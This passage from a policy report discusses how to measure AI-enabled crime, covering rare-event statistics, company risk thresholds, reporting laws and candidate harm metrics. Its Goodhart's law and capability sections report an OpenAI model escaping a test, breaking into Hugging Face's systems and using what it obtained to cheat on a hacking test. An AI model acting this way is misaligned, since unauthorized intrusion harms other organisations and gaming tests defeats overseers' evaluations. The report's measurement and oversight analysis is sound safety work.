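where M is the model's multiplier and a is the share of harm that comes from attackers who have adopted AI. If a model predicts that harm will triple and adopters account for 20 percent of it, harm should rise by only 40 percent. Losses reported to the FBI rose 26 percent in 2025 for all reasons combined, so an increase of that size would be hard to attribute. Without adoption data, someone whose forecast fails can always say that criminals haven't caught up yet.

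Wide ranges also make a forecast hard to refute. Almost any plausible loss from ransomware at small companies would fall between $8.8 million and $1.75 billion. Testing a forecast requires a narrower claim, such as the ratio of one year's losses to another's or a ranking of crimes by how fast they will grow.

Murray and colleagues note that AI and crime are both changing quickly, which makes it hard to link changes in one to changes in the other. They advise anyone attempting this to record what the best open-weight and the best closed models can do at each date. They also plan to publish predictions before trials of human performance with AI, which would give a cleaner result sooner. One of their ransomware models predicts that each gang will carry out substantially more attacks once AI can complete BountyBench, and security companies could check this. In the simulated experts' estimates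 for small companies, however, the most common figure is about 250 attempts per gang a year, compared with a best guess of 200 without AI. A 25 percent rise would be difficult to detect because nobody knows how many gangs there are.

### Attacks too rare to count

Multiplying past harm by an uplift fails when there is no past harm. If no amateur has ever attacked a uranium-processing plant, any multiple of the baseline is still zero. The most serious example is a biological attack that starts an epidemic, which could kill more people than all cybercrime, but researchers have no yearly count to compare with a forecast.

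Years without an attack do provide some evidence. If the chance of an attack is p each year and the years are independent, the chance of n quiet years in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that the record leaves reasonably plausible is the one that would produce such a quiet record only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three, and 3/n is an approximate 95 percent upper bound. It is a weak limit:

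| Years without an attack | Upper bound on the yearly chance |
|---|---|
| 50 | 6% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Fifty years without an attack are therefore compatible with a risk of 6 percent a year, or almost an even chance of an attack within a decade. Counting in months doesn't lower the bound, because 600 months without an attack give a bound of 0.5 percent a month, which is still about 6 percent a year.

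The rule also assumes that the risk is constant, but the worry is that AI raises it. Only the years since capable AI became available are relevant to the new risk. For four years without an attack, the approximation is inaccurate, and the exact bound is 53 percent a year, which is too high to be of much use. The record also wouldn't reveal a large increase in risk. If AI raised the yearly chance of an attack from 1 in 10,000 to 5 in 10,000, the average wait for one would still be 2,000 years.

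The bound is the highest risk consistent with the record, and the true risk may be far lower. The gap matters for policy because, if an attack would kill a million people, a risk of 6 percent a year means 60,000 expected deaths a year, while a risk of 1 in 10,000 means 100.

Researchers try to narrow this gap by asking experts for estimates. In Murray and colleagues' procedure, each expert privately gives a lowest value, a highest value, a best guess and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. The experts then discuss their reasons and estimate again. The questions can be quite specific. For example, the method paper mentions work in which Luca Righetti supposes that AI lets an additional 10 percent of science undergraduates make a virus as complex as influenza, and asks how much more likely an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist would become.

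The estimated risk can depend on how researchers combine the experts' estimates. Suppose three experts put the yearly risk at 1 in 100, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million. The ordinary average is about 1 in 300, almost entirely because of the highest estimate. The geometric mean, which averages the orders of magnitude, is 1 in 10,000. The simulation behind the nine cyber models gives every expert equal weight, so it behaves like the ordinary average. That is reasonable if each expert is equally likely to be right, but readers should also see the separate estimates. Experts on biological attack may never find out whether they were right, unlike weather forecasters, who learn from their mistakes within days.

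Near misses and precursor events provide more data. A near miss is an event that would have caused serious harm if luck or a last defense had not prevented it. A precursor is an event that completes some of the steps toward a catastrophe, such as a failed attempt to buy a dangerous pathogen. Analysts can then split the risk in two:

yearly risk = precursors per year × chance that a precursor leads to catastrophe

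In a hypothetical example, the authorities record four serious attempts in 20 years, or 0.2 a year, and all of them fail. If experts think such an attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, the yearly risk is 0.2 percent. But the record alone doesn't justify the 1 percent estimate, because four failures are compatible with a chance of success as high as 53 percent, which would make the yearly risk 11 percent. Without data on the attempts, 20 years with no successful attack would give an upper bound of 14 percent, so counting the four failures lowers the bound only slightly.

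Precursors are therefore most useful when there are many of them, or when other evidence shows how likely the remaining steps are to succeed. The laboratory trial with novices provides such evidence for one part of the path. Analysts also need to record what stopped each attempt. AI could make each attempt more likely to succeed without changing the number of attempts, and a count of precursors alone would not show the increased risk. Better screening of orders for biological materials would raise the count even if nothing else changed.

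Aviation regulators face the same problem with counting rare events. Murray and colleagues cite a US rule that failures preventing an aircraft from flying and landing safely must occur less than once in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating this directly would take three billion hours without such a failure. Engineers instead test the parts separately and calculate how failures could combine. Researchers can also study the steps of a biological attack separately. Unlike a faulty aircraft part, however, an attacker who fails at one step can look for a way around it.

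## Which measures laboratories and regulators should track

Risk models that predict losses are still research projects. A company deciding whether to release an AI model normally compares the model's test results with a threshold it set in advance. Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the AI governance research center GovAI, 11 other companies have followed, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union built on these policies. The companies' choice of what to measure has therefore also shaped the law.

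### Thresholds in company policies

The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from an industry group, lists the cyberattack thresholds that its members had in January 2026. Four of them, shortened, were:

| Company | What would cross the threshold |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | A model that can greatly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks |
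| Google DeepMind | A model that helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| OpenAI ("High") | A model that removes the bottlenecks on attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets |
| Meta | AI that takes over a well-protected company network by itself, exploits critical zero-days before defenders can patch them, or causes widespread economic damage through large-scale fraud |

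None of these thresholds requires a count of victims. The Forum classes Google DeepMind's as a capability threshold, even though its wording mentions expected harm. The Forum classes Meta's as outcome thresholds, but a company using them still has to judge beforehand how much closer a model would bring an attacker to the outcome. The Forum prefers capability thresholds because risk is harder to measure, and it concedes that nobody has defined "significant" uplift.

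The policies also aim at much larger harms than most crime statistics record. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts harm as severe only if thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or if the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. Losses reported to the FBI for 2025 totaled $20.9 billion, so AI could double them without causing severe harm by OpenAI's definition. OpenAI notes that its safeguards also cover lesser harms, but its thresholds don't measure them. Of the six companies on the Forum's list, only Meta has a threshold for economic damage from fraud, which accounts for most of the reported losses.

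Two of the policies have changed since January. Anthropic now publishes Risk Reports, and it says the first one judges catastrophic risk by considering its models' capabilities and safeguards together. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, includes rules for external review of these reports. OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI was still using the old levels in November, when it rated both of its GPT-6.2 models "Critical" for cybersecurity (EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026)).

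### What the law makes companies report

Reporting laws come closer to measuring harm, but most cover either an AI company's safety failures or a victim's losses, and hardly any connect the two.

| Rule | What companies must report | Deadline | Data on harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, violations of fundamental rights, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure, where a model contributed; the code adds serious security breaches involving the model | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Yes |
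| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic harm; theft or loss of control of a model that leads to death or injury; a model that deceives its developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Only for extreme events |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar incidents | 72 hours | Only for extreme events |
| US law on critical infrastructure (CIRCIA) | Major cyber incidents and ransom payments | 72 hours, or 24 for ransoms | Yes, but nothing on AI |

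California counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in property damage. If a gang used a model to steal $10 million from hundreds of people, the losses would fall far below that threshold. The EU's "serious harm to property" criterion might cover the theft, but only if the AI company found out about the victims, which it seldom does.

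California's law took effect in January 2026, and from 2027 the state must publish an anonymized summary of the reports each year. New York's takes effect in January 2027. The duties under CIRCIA depend on a final rule from CISA, which missed its October 2025 deadline. In the spring of 2026, the AI policy think tank IAPS was still urging Congress, in *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, to fund the office in charge. IAPS wants the government to use CIRCIA reports to track AI's effects. CIRCIA requires victims to describe the attackers' methods, but the reports would need an added question about AI to serve that purpose.

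### Acting on capability or on harm

OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra shows the drawbacks of acting on capability. OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and its release, and at first limited the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers. It warned that the new checks would sometimes stop legitimate work, including defensive security. The monitoring also adds about 20 percent to computing costs, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI took these steps before any criminal had used Astra, in response to test results and to a break-in by a different OpenAI model, which had escaped from a test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

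OpenAI and IAPS both favor acting early. OpenAI argues that new kinds of severe harm may call for strong safeguards before anyone suffers them. In October it described the present as a "defender's window", a short period in which defenders have the advantage (*Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*). IAPS put Chinese models about seven months behind American ones, so it expected them to match Claude Mythos Preview by November 2026 or sooner. The FBI's loss figures for 2026 should appear around April 2027. If IAPS is right and the Chinese models are free to download, a company that waited for those figures before restricting its own model would act about five months after criminals could get an equivalent elsewhere.

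The opposing view is that a high score isn't enough to justify a burdensome restriction, and that someone should first show what the model adds. Lukošiūtė and Swanda's critique of benchmarks tends to support this view, though hardly anyone argues that companies should always wait for victims. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* proposes measuring how much closer a model brings a particular attacker to a particular harm, and aiming safeguards at the barrier that the model weakens. It warns against restricting models so much that defenders can't use them. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum commentary, argues that when companies run models on their own servers, small-scale misuse will probably come first, somebody will notice it, and the company can then withdraw the model.

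That last argument fails for open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw. It also holds only if somebody notices the misuse, and the campaign against online shops had reached more than 1,100 attack projects before an outside researcher found its unsecured control panels.

The skeptics are on firmer ground when they ask what the comparison should be. For biological weapons, OpenAI compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021. By that standard almost any modern model gives substantial uplift, even one that adds nothing to what criminals can already download. But comparing each model only with its predecessors has the opposite fault. If five releases in a row each make attackers 1.3 times as effective as the last one did, no single release looks alarming, yet together they multiply effectiveness by

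1.3⁵ ≈ 3.7

Laboratories should publish both comparisons. The first shows how much the danger has grown, and the second shows how much of that danger restricting the new model could prevent.

The skeptics could also point out that OpenAI's scale has little room left to distinguish new models. GPT-6.2 Sol, the cheaper of the two November models, has the same top cybersecurity rating as GPT-6.2 Astra. If every new model crosses a threshold, it can't be used to decide which of them needs the strictest safeguards.

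An invented example helps to show what the two sides disagree about. Safeguards cost legitimate users $10 million a month. If the model really does add to crime, it adds $50 million a month in losses, and the safeguards would prevent half of that. They are then worth having if the chance that the model adds to crime is above 10/25, or 40 percent. That figure is the same however long the evidence takes to arrive, but the cost of guessing wrong is not:

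| Mistake | Evidence takes 15 months | Evidence takes 3 months |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards that were not needed | $150 million | $30 million |
| No safeguards when they were needed | $225 million | $45 million |

The second row is the $25 million a month in preventable losses minus the $10 million that the safeguards would have cost. Both sides therefore have reason to want faster data on harm. For a hosted model, it seems sensible to introduce safeguards based on capability, then use evidence of harm to decide which ones to keep. The example assumes that a company can add safeguards later and that losses come steadily. Neither assumption holds for releasing a model's weights or for a rare attack that could kill thousands, so decisions about those cases have to be based on capability.

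### Eight candidate measures

The table lists eight measures. "Published" means a named source proposes or already uses the measure, and "inference" means the measure follows from the evidence but no named source has proposed it in this form.

| Measure | Numerator | Denominator | Who holds the data | Delay | Main failure | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift at bottleneck steps, including deception and use of stolen logins | Success rate with the new model | Success rate with other available tools | Laboratories, government testers | Weeks to months | The step tested may not be the bottleneck | Published (CSIS, Frontier Model Forum); deception and logins are an inference |
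| Cost per successful intrusion against defended systems | Cost of all attempts | Successful attempts | Government testers | Weeks | Leaves out the cost of turning access into money | Inference from AISI's run costs |
| Confirmed misuse at constant detection effort | Accounts confirmed as misusing the model | Millions of accounts checked | AI companies | Weeks | Misses open-weight models | Inference |
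| AI involvement in investigated incidents | Incidents with AI confirmed, excluded or unknown, counted separately | All investigated incidents | Investigators, insurers | Months | Most cases may be "unknown" | Published in part (IAPS); the three groups are an inference |
| Systems compromised before patching | Systems that attackers entered before the patch | Systems exposed at disclosure | Security companies, software makers | Weeks to months | Misses intruders who hide well | Inference |
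| Surveyed loss per person | Losses that respondents report | People surveyed | Statistical agencies | A year or more | A few answers can dominate the total | Published (National Academies, for surveys) |
| Time to first confirmed criminal use | Days from a model's release to that use | None; one figure per model | AI companies, investigators | Unknown until it happens | One early case says little about harm | Inference |
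| Near misses | Attacks that luck or a last defense stopped | Attempts, where anyone can count them | AI companies, banks, victims | Days to months | Better reporting looks like more danger | Published (EU code of practice) |

A government that could add only one of these measures should choose the count of AI involvement, because investigators already open the cases and would only have to answer one more question. Suppose they look at 100 incidents and find AI confirmed in 20, excluded in 10 and unknown in 70. The true share is then between 20 and 90 percent. If the next year's figures are 30, 30 and 40, the range narrows to between 30 and 70 percent. Confirmed cases would have risen by half, but actual AI use could have fallen, so all three numbers are needed. Excluding AI will be hard in practice, since it usually takes the attacker's own machine or a very full record of the attack, and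 nearly every case may be "unknown" in the first years. Even a large "unknown" count would be useful to publish, because figures such as IBM's one in four don't show how often investigators couldn't tell.

Uplift trials are the measure closest to what laboratories already do. The Frontier Model Forum lists five abilities that may signal a crossed threshold: planning attacks, finding zero-days, writing complex malware, gaining higher privileges inside a system and autonomously attacking hardened targets. The list omits deceiving people and using stolen logins, which together started 35 percent of the breaches in Verizon's ranking. A trial could fill the gap by having volunteers try to talk a consenting help-desk worker into resetting a password. One group would have no AI, another the best free model and a third the new model, which would allow both comparisons described above.

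A laboratory needs a rule for what counts as a bottleneck when it chooses which steps of an attack to test. Otherwise, it can easily test whatever is convenient. Murray and colleagues report that the Google DeepMind team counted any step that takes at least 10 percent of an attack's total resources. CSIS cites a study in which nonexperts with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But the laboratory trial with 153 people found no clear benefit when participants had to carry out the work.

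The cost of an intrusion is easier to interpret because criminals already pay market prices for access. The measure is

cost per success = cost per attempt / success rate

In the offers that Verizon examined, an administrator's account cost about $600 more than an ordinary one. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy, which started inside the network and ended with administrative control, cost $168. At that price, using AI is cheaper than paying the extra $600 if more than 28 percent of runs succeed (168/600). Every run succeeded, but no one was monitoring the alerts. A more informative test would repeat the runs with a security team defending the same network and check whether the success rate stays above 28 percent. The comparison is rough because the accounts for sale belong to many different companies and a failed run may alert the victim.

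To estimate misuse per million accounts, the company would check a random sample each month with the same method. If it checks 100,000 accounts and confirms misuse in 40, the rate is 400 per million, with a 95 percent range of about 290 to 540. Rarer misuse requires a larger sample. At 10 per million, the same check would find about one account, and the company would have to check four million to find 40. It could reduce the work by sampling suspicious accounts more heavily and correcting for the oversampling when it calculates the rate. When it improves its detector, it should run the old one alongside for a few months.

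Surveys need large samples too. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 2.0 to 2.4 percent in the share of people who are defrauded, an agency would have to survey about 21,000 people each year. Estimates of dollar losses from the same survey would be much less reliable.

Measuring compromise before patching deserves more effort than it gets, partly because the measure policymakers see instead is poor. IAPS told them that the average time from disclosure to exploitation had fallen to 20 hours by April 2026. That number comes from Zero Day Clock, whose averages for recent vulnerabilities are too short because they can't yet include slower attacks.

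Time to first criminal use has the same weakness, so models with no confirmed use should stay in the data as unfinished cases. The measure could still show how long a restriction delays criminal use. If criminals first use openly sold models after two months and similar restricted ones after eight, the restriction delayed use by about six months.

Counts of near misses should separate misuse from cases in which a model misbehaved on its own. In September, OpenAI disclosed six safety incidents and began a new internal reporting process (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). Those incidents involved models that misbehaved on their own, so they don't measure misuse. A near miss in misuse would be a case in which a company banned an account after the account's agent had entered a victim's network but before the agent copied anything.

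### Goodhart's law

A measure that people use as a target tends to stop measuring well. This is Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in the 1970s that statistical relationships broke down when governments tried to use them for control.

The break-in at Hugging Face is an unusually literal case. OpenAI's models were taking a hacking test, and as CSIS recounts, the information they obtained in the break-in helped them cheat on it. A high score would then have shown that the models had the answers, not that they could solve the tasks. (The break-in itself was better evidence of their hacking ability than the score.)

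Companies can distort a measure of misuse without changing how much misuse occurs. Suppose that 1,000 in every million accounts misuse a model and the company catches 10 percent of them, so it reports 100 per million. If a regulator then sets a limit of 50 per million, the company can meet it by reducing its detection effort until it catches only 5 percent, which makes no victim safer. If the regulator instead rewarded high numbers of bans, the company could raise its count by banning harmless users.

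One defense is to measure detection separately. The regulator could secretly open 1,000 test accounts that imitate misuse and see how many the company catches:

| | Confirmed per million | Test accounts caught | Estimated misuse per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the limit | 100 | 100 of 1,000 (10%) | 100 / 0.10 = 1,000 |
| After the company halves its effort | 50 | 50 of 1,000 (5%) | 50 / 0.05 = 1,000 |

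The company gains nothing by cutting detection, because the estimate stays the same. The method works only if the test accounts are about as easy to catch as real criminals, and a regulator would have to keep updating the accounts as criminals change their methods.

Capability tests have a similar weakness, since a company could stay under a threshold by testing its model badly. OpenAI's framework tries to prevent this by requiring tests on a version that hardly ever refuses, with the best supporting software available, and by treating the result as a lower bound. Outside testers with secret tasks would be a stronger check. California's approach to incidents is sensible because it fines companies that fail to report but doesn't penalize them for the number of reports they file. If companies expected punishment for every near miss, they would soon stop recording them.

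### Joining AI companies' records to victims' losses

No organization can currently trace a case from a prompt to a loss, because AI companies hold the prompts while banks, insurers and police hold the records of losses. Linking these records would help classify cases in which AI involvement is now counted as "unknown". But prompt logs contain millions of innocent people's private conversations, and companies that have suffered a breach often keep the investigation confidential on their lawyers' advice.

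A statistical office could link police or insurance cases to AI companies' logs without anyone handing over whole databases. Police or insurers would remove the victim's name from a case and send the office the scam messages, malicious files and web addresses. The office would pass these to the AI companies, which would search their logs and report only whether they found a match and what the model had done. The office would then publish totals, leaving out any group so small that readers could identify someone.

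A match would confirm that the criminal used AI, but a failure to match would prove little, because the criminal may have used an open-weight model, edited the text or used a company that has already deleted its logs. Deletion is a serious problem for slow frauds such as investment scams, which can run for months before the victim complains. Anthropic (2026) reports that it has finished an internal study of how changes to its data-retention policy could improve its safeguards. Keeping logs longer would produce more matches, but it would also expose every user to more leaks and police demands. A company could instead delete the conversations and keep fingerprints, which are short codes computed from overlapping phrases in the text. Fingerprints would still match a lightly edited message, but they aren't fully anonymous, since anyone who had them could test a guess about what somebody wrote.

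A statistical office would be better suited to this work than a regulator or the police, because companies will share less with a body that can punish them. American law bars federal statistical agencies from using confidential survey data for enforcement, and CIRCIA stops regulators from punishing a victim based solely on its report. IAPS proposes a Bureau of Cyber Statistics, or a similar unit inside CISA, which could also be the clearinghouse that the National Academies panel wanted. The new office would need clear legal authority to query the AI companies. The 2015 law that protects companies when they share technical signs of an attack was written with malicious files and addresses in mind, and it was due to expire in September 2026 unless Congress renewed it.

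The office could begin with a trial that searches the logs of two or three AI companies for messages from one police force's closed investment-fraud cases, using 1,000 cases. It should mix in some messages that investigators know came from those companies' models. If the search found 80 percent of the known messages but only 3 percent of the others, text written by those companies' models would be a small part of these frauds. If it found only 10 percent of the known messages, the office would learn that the logs or the matching method weren't good enough before anyone built a national system on them.
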